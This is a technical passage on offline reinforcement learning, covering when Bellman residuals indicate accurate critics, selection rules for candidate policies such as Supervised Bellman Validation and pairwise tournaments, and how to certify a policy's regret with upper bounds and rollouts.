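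Training can diverge even when the function class contains the true values, as it does in the two-state example without rewards. There, the backup (1.98w, 1.98w) lies outside the class, so projection changes it. *Bellman completeness* rules this out by requiring the class to contain the backup of every function in it. Projection then leaves each backup unchanged, so the projected residual equals the ordinary one and the projected backup is still a contraction. If a separate regression estimates the backup, it is enough for the helper class to contain the backups.

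A larger class is at least as likely to be realizable, but it may lose completeness. For the same two states, a class that contains only the all-zero critic includes the true values and is complete, because the backup of zero is zero. Adding every critic of the form (w, 2w) keeps the true values in the class but makes it incomplete, because the new critics have backups outside the class. Adding a second feature that makes every pair of values possible restores completeness. Che points out that this restricts how one can expand a class. Engineers who respond to a high residual with a bigger network may reduce the approximation error but make the backups harder to represent.

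Completeness is a demanding condition because it applies to the backup of every critic in the class, including the wrong ones. Much recent theory is about whether a weaker condition would be enough.

### Lower bounds for learning from a log

Two results show that realizability is not enough, even when the data have good coverage. The first, which Ruosong Wang, Dean Foster and Sham Kakade published in 2020, assumes that every policy's value function is linear in known features and that the logged features vary substantially in every direction. These conditions would make ordinary regression easy, but the number of transitions needed to estimate a policy's value can still grow exponentially with the number of steps in the task.

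An error that grows by a factor of 1.188 at each step becomes about 5,500 times larger over 50 steps. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of transitions, so offsetting this growth would take about 30 million times as much data. This example gives some intuition for the theorem, although it concerns one training method and the theorem covers every method. In both, small errors in later values can grow as they pass back to earlier states.

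Linear features can vary in every direction even when the log misses important states. Better coverage does not solve the problem, as Dylan Foster and colleagues showed in 2021. According to the summary of their result in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2026), even with a bounded concentrability coefficient for all policies and a class that contains all their value functions, the amount of data required can grow with the number of states, which function approximation was supposed to prevent.

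These worst-case results show that some problems satisfying the assumptions are intractable, not that all of them are. But they rule out a general argument that a small estimated residual is enough whenever the network is large enough to represent the answer and the data are broad. The argument would also have to assume some further property of the problem or the data.

### What recent work recovers

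**Whole trajectories.** The lower bound of Foster and colleagues applies to separate transitions. Tkachuk and colleagues study logs of complete runs, which also record how the states and actions at different steps depend on one another. If every policy has a value function that is linear in known features and the coverage coefficient C for all policies is bounded, they can evaluate a policy with a number of runs proportional to

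C⁵H⁷d³/ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors. Here H is the number of steps, d the number of features and ε the permitted error in the policy's value. The operator must know the probabilities with which the logging policy chose its actions. For finding a good policy, that knowledge is unnecessary, and the power of C falls from five to three.

The formula is polynomial but large. With C, H and d all equal to 10 and ε equal to 1, it gives 10¹⁵ runs, ignoring constants. This is an upper bound, so far fewer runs may be enough, but no log that people could collect would be large enough to certify a policy using the bound itself. The conditions are also hard to relax. Tkachuk and colleagues list negative results for classes that contain only the value function of the policy under study, and for nonlinear classes that contain the value functions of all policies.

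**Partial coverage.** In many applications, the log covers the optimal policy but not all others. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that realizability of Q\* and Bellman completeness are not enough in this setting, even when the class has only four functions and the optimal policy's coefficient is at most 2.

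Their construction resembles the fork. The first action leads to one of two large groups of states, which then lead to two end states, A and B. An agent that acts optimally afterwards earns 1 at either end. The log contains the action that earns this reward at B, but at A the reward comes from one of two untried actions, and the learner cannot tell which from the log. The safe choice is therefore the first action that leads to B, but the groups are so large that the learner seldom sees the same intermediate state twice and cannot easily trace which action that is. The only other clue is that this action gives a slightly higher immediate reward, by an average of Δ. With enough intermediate states, the number of transitions needed grows as 1/Δ², so an advantage of 0.01 instead of 0.1 requires a hundred times as many.

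The learner in this example can know the optimal values almost exactly and still not know which policy is safe to deploy. Liu and colleagues therefore separate estimating values from deciding under the remaining uncertainty. Completeness helps with estimation, and they identify several sufficient conditions for the decision, including a large enough gap between the best and second-best actions or a penalty for departing from a reference policy.

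The divergence described above arises because the data distribution differs from the policy's own. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) corrects this by weighting each transition in the regression by the ratio of the policy's occupancy to the data distribution. The occupancy starts from the states in the log. With the usual discount, the projected operator shrinks errors by a factor of √γ per round, without assuming completeness.

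In Kolter's example, the weights reduce the first state's share from 71.1 to 50.2 per cent. The critic with zero projected residual then has values of about 0.999 and 1.050 instead of 10.5 and 11.0. The general guarantee is looser. At γ = 0.99, the value error is at most about 200 times the smallest error achievable in the class, with both errors measured under the policy's occupancy.

The method needs coverage of the policy and a good estimate of the ratio, so it shifts some of its assumptions to a second function class, which must contain that ratio. It also requires a convex class, one that contains every average of any two of its functions. Ordinary fixed-size neural networks do not meet this condition.

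### Searching for the smallest optimality residual

An operator who accepts the approximation floor may just want the critic in the class with the smallest residual. For the evaluation residual with linear features, finding it is a convex least-squares problem. The optimality residual is harder to minimize because the maximum in T changes the objective whenever the greedy action changes. Donghwan Lee and Hyukjun Yang analyse this case in *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*. The sum of squared residuals is quadratic as long as the greedy policy stays the same, but the pieces for different greedy policies meet at kinks, and the function can have several local minima.

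Suppose one state has two actions that both lead back to it, with rewards of −1 and −0.9. The critic has one parameter θ and gives the actions the values θ and −θ. At γ = 0.99, the sum of squared residuals has two local minima, about 1.01 near θ = 0.45 and about 0.82 near θ = −0.50, and it rises to 1.81 at θ = 0 between them. Gradient descent on this sum from a positive θ settles in the first minimum, where the greedy policy always takes the worse action and its discounted return is 10 lower than that of always taking the better one.

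Lee and Yang prove that their version of gradient descent approaches stationary points, where no small change gives a first-order improvement, but not that it reaches the global minimum. At a kink, even a peak can be stationary, and a search that starts at exactly θ = 0 in the example never moves. A smoothed version replaces the maximum with a soft maximum, which removes the kinks, but there may still be several local minima. These guarantees are still stronger than those for repeated projected backups, which may not converge.

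A high residual after training could therefore come from the approximation floor or from a search stuck in a poor local minimum. Restarting from different parameters can reveal a stuck search if one of the runs reaches a lower residual. If all the runs end at similar residuals, the floor becomes the more likely explanation, but this does not prove it.

### Bellman calibration

Since the full residual is so hard to test, one can ask for less. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, group states by the value that the critic predicts. A critic V for a policy π is Bellman calibrated if, within each group, the average backup equals the predicted value:

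E[r + γV(s′) | V(s) = v] = v for every predicted value v.

Weather forecasters use a similar standard when they check that it rains on 30 per cent of the days they gave a 30 per cent chance of rain. The true value function always meets this standard, so a critic that fails it is wrong.

The test replaces regression on the full state with regression on a single number, the predicted value v, and requires neither realizability nor completeness. The operator fits a curve m(v) to the sampled targets on part of the log. The average of (target − v)(m(v) − v) over the rest of the log estimates the squared calibration error. This product avoids the variance term, as double sampling does, because the noise in a held-out target is unrelated to the fitted curve.

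If another policy collected the log, each target needs a correction for the difference in actions. The correction combines the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities with a model of the backup. It gives the right average if either the ratio or the model is correct, so knowing the action probabilities is enough to get the average right.

Calibration detects errors of scale well. If a critic adds 100 to both true values at the fork's end states, it predicts 140 and 159, while the average backups are 139 and 158. Van der Laan and Kallus also give a procedure that repeatedly fits a new curve from the original predictions to the backups. Here it would move 140 to 40 and 159 to 59. The all-zero critic has zero calibration error in both of Sutton and Barto's processes, so the calibration error does not depend on whether B has a hidden second version.

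However, the critic that values s_L and s_R at 49.5 is also perfectly calibrated when the data contain them equally often. The average backup in the group equals the prediction of 49.5 because the Bellman errors of +0.095 and −0.095 cancel. The critic is still wrong by 9.5 in both states, and its greedy policy may lose 18.81. No curve can correct both values, because any function of the prediction gives the same output for both states.

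Van der Laan and Kallus prove a bound in which this limitation is a separate term. The root mean square value error is at most the sum of the calibration error and the *refinement error*, multiplied by a coverage factor and divided by 1 − γ. The refinement error is the smallest error that any function of the original predictions could have. In the example, the calibration error is 0 and the refinement error is 9.5. We can estimate the calibration error from a log of transitions, but the refinement error depends on the true values, which we were trying to do without. Calibration also concerns only one policy's predicted values, so those predictions can pass the test even if another policy would do better.

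### When training moves the target

Neural networks add a problem that a low final residual can hide. The squared residual for one transition contains both the current estimate Q(s, a) and the estimate Q(s′, a′) inside the target, so minimising it directly changes both. If Q(s, a) is δ below the target, a gradient step raises it in proportion to δ and lowers Q(s′, a′) in proportion to γδ. At γ = 0.99, the two changes are almost equal in size. If Q(s′, a′) was already correct, the step would make it wrong.

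Suppose a corridor state c leads to s_R without a reward. Its true value is 58.41, but the network's shared parameters hold its estimate at 30, while s_R has its correct value of 59. The residual is 30 − 58.41 = −28.41 at c and zero at s_R. If the training method adjusts only the value of s_R and weights both squared residuals equally, their sum is smallest when that value is about 30.3. The residual at c is then almost zero, and the one at s_R is about −0.29.

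The largest residual has fallen by a factor of about a hundred, but the estimate at c is exactly as wrong as before and the estimate at s_R is now wrong by 28.7. The residual at s_R is only a hundredth of the value error there. If the critic still values s_L correctly at 40, a one-step lookahead at the fork now chooses left, where before it would have chosen right, and the policy loses 18.81.

Scherrer explains that when a linear critic can represent the values of later states exactly but not those of earlier ones, minimising the residual generally makes the later values less accurate in order to reduce the residual at the earlier states. Scherrer warns that this can do serious harm in decision problems, because an agent chooses by comparing the values of future states. Fujimoto and colleagues also caution against using the Bellman error as a training objective.

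Holding the target fixed during each update, as DQN does with an earlier copy of the network, prevents the optimiser from directly adjusting the target to fit the estimate. At c, the method would leave the value of s_R unchanged, and the large residual would remain visible. But the states share parameters, so an update for one state can still change the value of the next, and the target includes that change after each refresh. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* (2021) cites Baird's 1995 counterexample, in which such updates can diverge even with a fixed policy and a fixed source of data.

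A plot of the residual during training does not show which side of the Bellman equation changed. An operator can find out by also recording the critic's values at a fixed set of states, especially those near the end of a task or in long-lasting situations such as s_R. If the value there falls from 59 to 30.3 while the residual improves and the recorded rewards stay the same, the operator has reason to reject the improvement.

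## Ranking candidate policies by Bellman error

Engineers usually train several critics, varying the algorithm, network size and stopping time, and then choose one. If they cannot run the candidate policies, they have to choose using logged data. Ranking the candidates is easier than verifying one, because a score that is too loose to bound the regret can still put the better candidates first.

A good ranking cannot replace verification, because the best of several candidates can still be bad. If every candidate goes left at the fork, even a perfect ranking selects a policy that loses 18.81. Selecting the candidate with the lowest estimated residual also biases that estimate downward. If 100 candidates have the same true residual, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the lowest estimate will be about 2.5σ too low on average. An operator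 who wants to report the selected policy's residual should therefore estimate it again on fresh data.

The task comes in two versions. In the first, each candidate is an estimate of Q*, and the operator wants the one whose greedy policy has the highest return. In the second, the candidates are critics for a fixed policy, and the operator wants the one that best predicts that policy's return. To choose between policies in the second version, the operator selects a critic for each policy and compares the predicted returns.

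The main alternative to residual scores is *fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE), which estimates a policy's return directly. It starts from any critic, computes the target r + γQ(s′, a′) for each logged transition, with a′ drawn from the policy, and fits a new critic to these targets by regression. It then recomputes the targets with the new critic and repeats. The final critic's value at the starting state is the estimated return. FQE needs no residual to compare policies, but someone has to choose its network and learning rate. Lee and colleagues point out that using such an estimator only moves the selection problem to the estimator.

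### Critics trained to have small residuals

In 2022, Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether a low residual identifies an accurate critic. They used five robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. The evaluated policy was fully trained, and both it and the simulator were deterministic. Each TD error therefore equals the residual, so the variance term cannot explain any failure.

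The logs came from noisier versions of the same controller. At a noise level of 0.5, the controller took a random action half of the time, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 disturbed its actions, which lie between −1 and 1. Two methods then trained critics on each log. Bellman residual minimisation (BRM) reduces the mean squared TD error directly by changing both the estimate and the target, while FQE changes only the estimate.

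The table shows the results on HalfCheetah. The value error is the mean absolute error divided by the controller's average true value, so 0.50 means the critic's mean error was half of that average.

| Noise in the log | BRM: squared residual | BRM: value error | FQE: squared residual | FQE: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,375.71 | 0.13 |
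| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 1,219.08 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |

At noise 0.5, the BRM critic's squared residual was 1,600 times smaller than the FQE critic's, but its value error was twice as large. On every noisy log in all five tasks, FQE had the larger residual and the smaller value error. As noise increased from 0.1 to 0.5, BRM's residual fell while its value error rose.

BRM was also poor at distinguishing policies. Its estimates were usually closer to the value of the noisy policy that collected the log than to that of the policy under evaluation. On the noisiest logs, it gave the same value to the fully trained controller and to a worse version with a tenth of the training.

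Missing transitions explain only part of this failure. In a further experiment, the log was one complete run of the controller, with all 1,000 transitions. The comparison included a Monte Carlo critic, which regresses on observed returns and does not use the Bellman equation. On HalfCheetah, the BRM critic had an average absolute residual of 0.41 and an average value error of 23.39, while the Monte Carlo critic had a residual of 2.76 and a value error of 2.75. The BRM critic's errors had the same sign over long stretches of the run, so they mostly cancelled in the residual. The critic with the smallest residual was the least accurate of the three on HalfCheetah and Hopper, but the most accurate on Ant and Humanoid.

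Residuals were more informative when all the critics came from one training method. For each method and task, Fujimoto and colleagues trained 60 critics on logs with different noise levels, then measured residuals and value errors on fresh runs of the policy. The correlation between residuals and value errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.99 for BRM. For FQE, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.81 on four tasks but was only 0.11 on Humanoid. These results support ranking within one method, though an operator who has fresh runs of the policy can already measure its return from them.

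The correlation did not hold on other data. When the test data came from the controller with a noise level of 0.1, the correlation was negative for BRM in all five tasks and ranged from −0.90 to 0.85 for FQE. FQE's training loss was no better as a score than the residual.

FQE can produce accurate critics with large residuals because it uses the Bellman equation to make regression targets. One exact backup reduces the largest value error on the log if the errors at the next state-action pairs, after averaging and discounting, are all smaller than that largest error. During training, the critic therefore has to generalise reasonably well to pairs missing from the log. This makes the choice of network and other settings especially important, and FQE has no internal check on it.

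### Supervised Bellman Validation

Zitovsky and colleagues defended residual-based selection in 2023. They attributed its earlier failures to poor estimates of the residual, logs that covered too few state-action pairs, or candidates that all had high residuals.

Part of their argument is that if each state-action pair makes up at least a share ψ of the data, and a critic's root mean square optimality residual is at most ε, then the critic's greedy policy has a regret of at most 2ε/(ψ(1 − γ)²). A lower residual therefore raises the guaranteed minimum return, which supports using the residual as a score. But the guarantee is weak. With equal data from the fork's four state-action pairs and γ = 0.99, the bound is 80,000ε, so guaranteeing a regret of at most 1 would require a residual of at most 0.0000125.

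A test problem with four states shows that the third reason matters. The candidates were Q* and 29 fitted critics. Zitovsky and colleagues classed a residual as high if it exceeded that of a critic that is zero everywhere. Among the high-residual candidates, the one with the lowest residual had a return of only 0.185, while the highest return in that group was 0.953. After they added the low-residual candidates, the critics with the lowest residuals all had near-optimal returns.

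The zero critic is a convenient reference because its residual is the average reward with its sign reversed. But having a smaller mean squared residual than the zero critic is only a first check. If the data contain s_L and s_R equally often, the zero critic's mean squared residual is 0.254. The critic that values both states at 49.5 has a mean squared residual of 0.009, and its greedy policy can still lose 18.81.

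To address the first reason, the paper introduced *Supervised Bellman Validation* (SBV), which uses the backup regression described earlier:

1. Split the log by whole trajectories, with about 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for validation.
2. Train every candidate critic on the training part.
3. For each candidate Q, fit the backup regression g(s, a) on the training part, and choose its settings by their squared prediction error on the validation part.
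4. Average (Q − g)² over the validation part.
5. Select the candidate with the lowest average.

Unlike FQE, the regression has known targets, so an operator can tune it on held-out data as in ordinary supervised learning. FQE's results depended heavily on settings that an operator cannot tune this way. In a bicycle-balancing task, its three top-ranked policies had an average return of 0.239 with one setting and 0.878 with another, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a simulated mobile-health task, the corresponding figures were 0 and 0.984. In three of four cases, FQE also ranked highest a critic trained with the same algorithm and settings that FQE was using.

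Only SBV did well on both of these tasks. Squared TD error worked well on the bicycle because that task has little randomness, but it did badly in the noisy health task. Importance sampling, which reweights logged returns by how likely the policy under evaluation was to take the logged actions, worked well in the health task, where runs lasted 25 steps and rewards were frequent. On the bicycle, the first reward usually came after nearly 100 steps, and importance sampling estimated a return of zero for almost every policy.

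The largest test used four Atari games, with three logs per game. Each log had 10 million transitions for training and 2.5 million for validation. The 100 candidates per log came from two versions of DQN, one with a shallow network and one with a deeper one, each saved at 50 points during training. The table gives the average return of the five candidates that each method ranked highest. A score of 0 per cent matches the worst five candidates, and 100 per cent matches the best five.

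| Method | Pong | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBV | 95% | 81% | 69% | 65% |
| Mean squared TD error | 87% | 64% | 60% | 47% |
| Importance sampling | 66% | 37% | 43% | 24% |
| FQE, one log per game | 98% | 41% | 53% | 34% |

SBV had a higher average than squared TD error in every game, although the ranges over the three logs overlapped in all but Seaquest. FQE was slightly better on Pong. In the other three games, FQE usually ranked the shallow networks above the deep ones, even though the deep ones produced the best policies. Because the scale is relative to the candidates, a score of 95 per cent doesn't mean the selected policies played Pong well.

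SBV took almost a week per Atari log on six A100 GPUs, compared with less than ten minutes on each of the smaller tasks. It also did poorly when all the Atari candidates were shallow networks, whose residuals stayed high throughout training. On Seaquest, replacing the original DQN network with a deeper one reduced the error of the backup regression from 0.097 to 0.065, and using the deeper network as the critic raised the policy's return from 7,169 to 22,573. SBV suits problems with a small set of discrete actions, and it cannot currently tune actor-critic methods.

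Lee and colleagues solved a narrower problem in 2022, choosing between function classes when each class contains the previous one. Their method, ModBE, trains a critic with a small class and tests whether a larger class fits the same frozen targets clearly better. If it does, ModBE rejects the small class. Given data that cover all policies, ModBE's regret is of the same order as it would be if the operator had known the smallest Bellman-complete class in advance. ModBE cannot compare arbitrary candidates, such as critics trained with different learning rates.

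### Tournaments between candidates

SBV needs a regression for each candidate. A tournament avoids these regressions by using the other candidates to decide which errors to look for. The three methods below score each candidate by its worst result against any opponent and select the one with the lowest score.

Tengyang Xie and Nan Jiang published the Batch Value-Function Tournament (BVFT) in 2021. For each pair of candidates, the method groups state-action pairs so that both candidates are roughly constant within each group. Then, for each candidate, it averages the sampled targets within each group and compares the average with the candidate's value. If one candidate is exact, the true values are also roughly constant within each group, so the grouping does not hide the other candidate's errors.

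At the fork, suppose the log contains s_L and s_R equally often. One candidate has the true values, 40 and 59, and a "flat" candidate values both states at 49.5. The exact candidate separates the states into two groups, where the flat candidate's average targets are 49.405 and 49.595. The flat candidate's root mean square error is therefore 0.095, while the exact candidate's is zero. If we replace the exact candidate with one that values both states at 45, the states form a single group. The flat candidate's average target is then 49.5, so its error is zero.

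BVFT assumes that the true value function is among the candidates. The number of transitions it needs grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. Lee and colleagues add that its coverage assumption is stronger than theirs. The operator must also decide how finely to divide the values. If each group contains only one transition, the average target is just that transition's target, and the method reduces to squared TD error.

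**LSTD-Tournament.** Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, replaced the groups with test functions like those in the minimax tests. The candidates are critics for a fixed policy, and each candidate's values serve as a test function for the others. The score of candidate Qᵢ is

max over k of |average of Qₖ(s, a) · δᵢ|,

where δᵢ is Qᵢ's TD error for that policy. The name comes from least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD), a method for fitting linear critics, from which the rule derives.

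The guarantee again requires an exact candidate. It also requires that a 2 × 2 matrix, computed from the exact candidate and each rival, be invertible. Let σ be the smallest singular value of any of these matrices, V the largest possible return and m the number of candidates. With probability 1 − δ, the selected critic's error in predicting the policy's return is at most

(24V³/σ) √(log(8m/δ)/n).

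The number of transitions needed therefore grows as 1/ε², more slowly than for BVFT, but the constants are large. With the exact and flat candidates, 3,200 transitions and a failure probability of 5 per cent, the bound is more than two million, even though no prediction between 0 and 100 can be wrong by more than 100.

**Pairwise Bellman validation.** The bound above also deteriorates when two candidates are almost identical, because the matrix is then almost singular, although choosing either candidate would be harmless. van der Laan and colleagues, in their paper of October 2026, avoid this problem by using differences between candidates as test functions. Write h = Qᵢ − Qⱼ, and let h′ be the same difference at the next state, averaged over the policy's actions. In pairwise Bellman validation (PBV), the score of candidate i against opponent j is

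|average of h · δᵢ| − ¼ |average of h · (h − γh′)|.

An all-zero critic takes part as an additional opponent, but the rule cannot select it.

If opponent j is exact, h is candidate i's value error, and the first term multiplies that error by the residual, which helps with the cancellation of errors. The two earlier critics have the same average absolute residual, but PBV ranks them correctly against an exact opponent. The critic that is 100 too high everywhere scores 100 − 25 = 75, and the one with random errors of +1 or −1 scores about 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

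The second term penalizes very inaccurate opponents. When no candidate is exact, even the best one has some residual, and a bad opponent could inflate that candidate's score because h would be large. The first term grows in proportion to h and the penalty grows with h squared, so distant opponents have less influence.

The table applies both rules to the fork's end states, with the misleading critic from earlier sections as a third candidate. The "without" columns show the scores when the exact critic is excluded.

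| Critic | Values of s_L and s_R | Size of residuals | LSTD score with exact critic | LSTD score without | PBV score with exact critic | PBV score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 40, 59 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Flat | 49.5, 49.5 | 0.095 | 0.903 | 0.048 | 0.677 | 0.047 |
| Misleading | 50, 49 | 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.750 | 0.049 |

Both rules select the exact critic when it is available. Without it, the other two critics' scores fall by a factor of 14 to 19, although neither critic has changed. A low tournament score can therefore mean either that a candidate is accurate or that no opponent exposes its errors.

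PBV's guarantee holds even if no candidate is exact, but it requires *coercivity*, which means that for some positive κ, every difference h between a candidate and the best one must satisfy the condition that the absolute value of the average of h(h − γh′) is at least κ times the average of h². When the data follow the policy's long-run distribution, this holds with κ = 1 − γ. Under coercivity, the selected critic's value error exceeds the best candidate's by at most 2/κ times the best candidate's root mean square residual, plus a sampling term that shrinks as 1/√n. If κ = 0.01 and the best candidate's residual is 0.1, the first term is 20.

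Coercivity can fail on other data. In the earlier two-state example without rewards, the critic with values w and 2w has TD errors of −0.98w and 0.02w. If 2 of every 51 logged transitions start in the first state, the average product of value and TD error is exactly zero, because 2 × 0.98 equals 49 × 0.04. LSTD-Tournament and PBV then both give this critic the same score as the exact critic, zero, however large w is.

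An importance-weighted version of PBV removes this condition with the occupancy weighting described earlier. The operator has to estimate the occupancy ratio, and van der Laan and colleagues select it with a second tournament. They also dampen extreme weights by raising them to the power 1/5, which introduces some bias.

### Results on Hopper and DeepOPE

Liu and colleagues tested their method on 15 versions of the Hopper environment that differed in gravity or noise level. One version served as the real environment and supplied 3,200 logged transitions. The candidate values came from simulated runs in each version rather than from trained critics, because FQE can be unstable and its errors are hard to control. Since the real environment was among the 15, the assumption that one candidate is exact held apart from simulation error.

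LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable method in these tests, while BVFT's results mostly matched those of squared TD error. Choosing was hardest when the candidates differed moderately. Very similar candidates all gave good predictions, and very different ones were easy to tell apart. When the experiment excluded the true environment, all methods had larger errors.

van der Laan and colleagues reused these Hopper data and added DeepOPE, a benchmark with four MuJoCo tasks. They trained 60 FQE critics for each of 220 combinations of task, log and policy. The table gives the mean absolute error in the predicted return. Hopper errors are in units of return, and DeepOPE errors are fractions of the range between the best and worst benchmark policies.

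| Selection rule | Hopper, 15 candidates | Hopper, poor coverage | Hopper, 5 candidates | DeepOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBV | 1.78 | 5.26 | 1.25 | 0.599 |
| PBV with importance weights | 2.31 | 5.25 | 1.61 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 1.89 | 0.587 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised differences | 3.09 | 8.04 | 1.36 | 0.597 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 2.56 | 0.733 |

On the main Hopper problems, PBV's error was about a quarter of squared TD error's. Poor coverage tripled PBV's error. Importance weights did not help there, but they helped in separate tests where about a tenth of the logged runs came from the policy under evaluation.

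The DeepOPE results are much less encouraging. The tournament methods beat squared TD error and hardly differed from one another, but their average error was about 0.6 of the range between the best and worst policies' returns. Someone who knew that range could always guess its midpoint and never be off by more than half the range. The large errors may come as much from the candidate critics as from the selection rules, since there is no guarantee that any of the 60 critics is accurate. An error shared by all policies would also leave their ranking unchanged, but these predictions are too inaccurate to forecast a policy's return.

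### When to estimate returns directly

Fujimoto and colleagues agree with defenders of residual scores that missing data can make the residual meaningless, and that a smaller residual does not always mean a better critic. Zitovsky and colleagues, who defend these scores, report an imperfect correlation between residual and return in their test problem. They argue that selection can still succeed because it only has to put a good candidate at the top. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that residuals cannot rank arbitrary critics, even with data from the policy itself.

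The experiments differ enough for both conclusions to hold. The MuJoCo study compared the evaluation residual of a fixed policy with value error, while the Atari study compared the optimality residual with the return of the greedy policy. The BRM critics were also trained to minimise the score later used to judge them, whereas all the Atari candidates came from DQN, which holds its targets fixed. A score is usually less informative about candidates trained to optimise it, so this difference may account for much of the disagreement.

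Liu and colleagues accept the criticisms but reply that no clear alternative avoids these problems. They attribute many of the failures to poor coverage, which makes the task hard for any method, and argue that researchers should try to reduce the error in predicted returns rather than look for a high correlation. Poor coverage could explain the failures on the noisy logs, but not the HalfCheetah experiment with one complete run, where no data were missing and the worst critic still had the lowest residual. If one of the candidates is accurate, PBV addresses that problem better because it weights the residual by an estimate of the value error.

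If an operator can run the candidate policies safely, measuring their returns is better than any of these scores. With only logged data, importance sampling is a reasonable choice for short tasks in which the logging policy often took the same actions as the candidate. It multiplies the weights from every step, so it quickly becomes unreliable in longer tasks. If the logging policy chose the candidate's action half the time, a run of 20 matching actions has a weight of about a million.

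For longer tasks, FQE is the usual direct estimate, and a residual score can help choose its settings. Zitovsky and colleagues suggest tuning FQE with SBV and then selecting the policy with FQE. This would also extend the approach to actor-critic methods, but running both may take too much computation. PBV can make the same choice without fitting any further models. When a few trial runs are possible, the operator can use the residual to narrow a hundred candidates to five, as in the Atari experiment, and then measure the returns of those five.

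## Building a certificate from an upper bound and rollouts

An operator can measure a policy's return by running it, but the return alone doesn't show how much better another policy could do. A return of 39.6 at the fork is poor because the best policy earns 58.41, but it would be excellent if the best policy earned 40. To bound the regret, the operator also needs an upper bound on the optimal return. Any function whose Bellman residual has the right sign at every state gives such a bound, even if the residual is large.

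### A residual that is never negative

Let U be a function that gives each state a number, and suppose that

U(s) ≥ T U(s) at every state s.

The optimality residual U − T U is then never negative, and it follows that U ≥ V* at every state. The proof uses the fact that larger inputs to T give larger outputs. Applying T to both sides gives T U ≥ T(T U), and repeating this gives

U ≥ T U ≥ T²U ≥ T³U ≥ …

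Because T is a contraction, the sequence converges to V*, so U ≥ V*.

The regret of any policy π from the starting state is therefore at most U(start) − V^π(start). This bound holds however π was trained and however large its critic's residuals are. It also holds if π is randomized, has memory, or has no critic.

At the fork, let U be 60 on the right, 41 on the left and 59.4 at the start.

| State | U | T U | U − T U |
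|---|---|---|---|
| s_R | 60 | 0.59 + 0.99 × 60 = 59.99 | 0.01 |
| s_L | 41 | 0.40 + 0.99 × 41 = 40.99 | 0.01 |
| s | 59.4 | max(0.99 × 41, 0.99 × 60) = 59.4 | 0 |

The right-going policy earns 58.41, so its regret is at most 0.99. The left-going policy earns 39.6, so its regret is at most 19.8. The actual regrets are 0 and 18.81, so both regret bounds are too large by 0.99, the amount by which U exceeds V* at the start. The constant function U = 100 also passes the test, because no reward exceeds 1, but it gives a regret bound of 41.59 even for the optimal policy, so a large bound doesn't prove that a policy is bad.

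The size of the residual still determines how tight the bound is. If U − T U lies between 0 and ε everywhere, U exceeds V* by at most ε/(1 − γ). Here ε is 0.01, so U can exceed V* by at most 1, and it does so by exactly 1 at s_R and s_L.

An ordinary critic V can also supply U. If its residual V − T V is never below −b, then V + b/(1 − γ) passes the test, because adding a constant c raises V by c and T V by only γc. The misleading critic from earlier sections values s_L at 50, s_R at 49 and s at 49.5, with a lowest residual of −0.1. Adding b/(1 − γ) = 10 gives 60, 59 and 59.5, which pass. The greedy policy for this critic takes the wrong branch, left, and earns 39.6 from s, so even this critic, once shifted, shows that the policy may be losing as much as 59.5 − 39.6 = 19.9.

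The test also works at γ = 1, where the Bellman equation can have many solutions, provided that U and the rewards are never negative. In that case U ≥ TⁿU ≥ Tⁿ0, and Tⁿ0 is the best return within n steps, which rises to V* as n grows, so U ≥ V*. In the earlier problem with the actions "wait" and "finish", the value 0.7 had zero residual although its greedy policy waited forever. The best return is 0.5, so 0.7 is a valid upper bound. The waiting policy earns nothing in rollouts, so the gap between the bound and its return is 0.7, which makes the failure visible.

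### Measuring the policy's return

A rollout is one run of the policy from the starting state. Averaging the discounted returns of n independent rollouts gives an estimate of V^π(start), and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this estimate is likely to be too high. If every return lies between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true value is no lower than the average minus

B √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

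With B = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this margin is about 1.22. It only has to guard against overestimating the return, because an underestimate makes the certificate looser but still valid. The right-going policy's certified regret becomes 0.99 + 1.22 = 2.21. Halving the margin takes four times as many rollouts, and a margin of 0.1 would take about 1.5 million. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the returns. Inequalities that also use their measured spread can give a much smaller margin when the returns hardly vary.

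Every rollout has to stop at some point, but if rewards are never negative, stopping early is harmless because it can only lower the measured return. The effect is also small. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the rewards after the first 1,000 steps add at most 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004, to the return.

If the operator uses the same rollouts to choose a policy and to certify it, the margin has to hold for all the candidates at once. Replacing δ with δ/100 ensures this for 100 candidates and, with 10,000 rollouts each, raises the margin from 1.22 to 1.95. Alternatively, the operator can run the selected policy again and certify it with the new rollouts, which keeps the smaller margin.

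### Linear programming

V* is the smallest function that satisfies the inequality, so one can find it by minimising a weighted sum of the values U(s), with positive weights, subject to

U(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[U(s′)] for every state s and action a.

Replacing the maximum in T with one constraint for each action gives a linear program. *The Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming* (de Farias and Van Roy, 2003) makes this program smaller by requiring U to be a weighted sum of a few chosen functions of the state, so the solver only has to find the weights. Any U that meets all the constraints is a valid upper bound, even if the chosen functions cannot represent V*.

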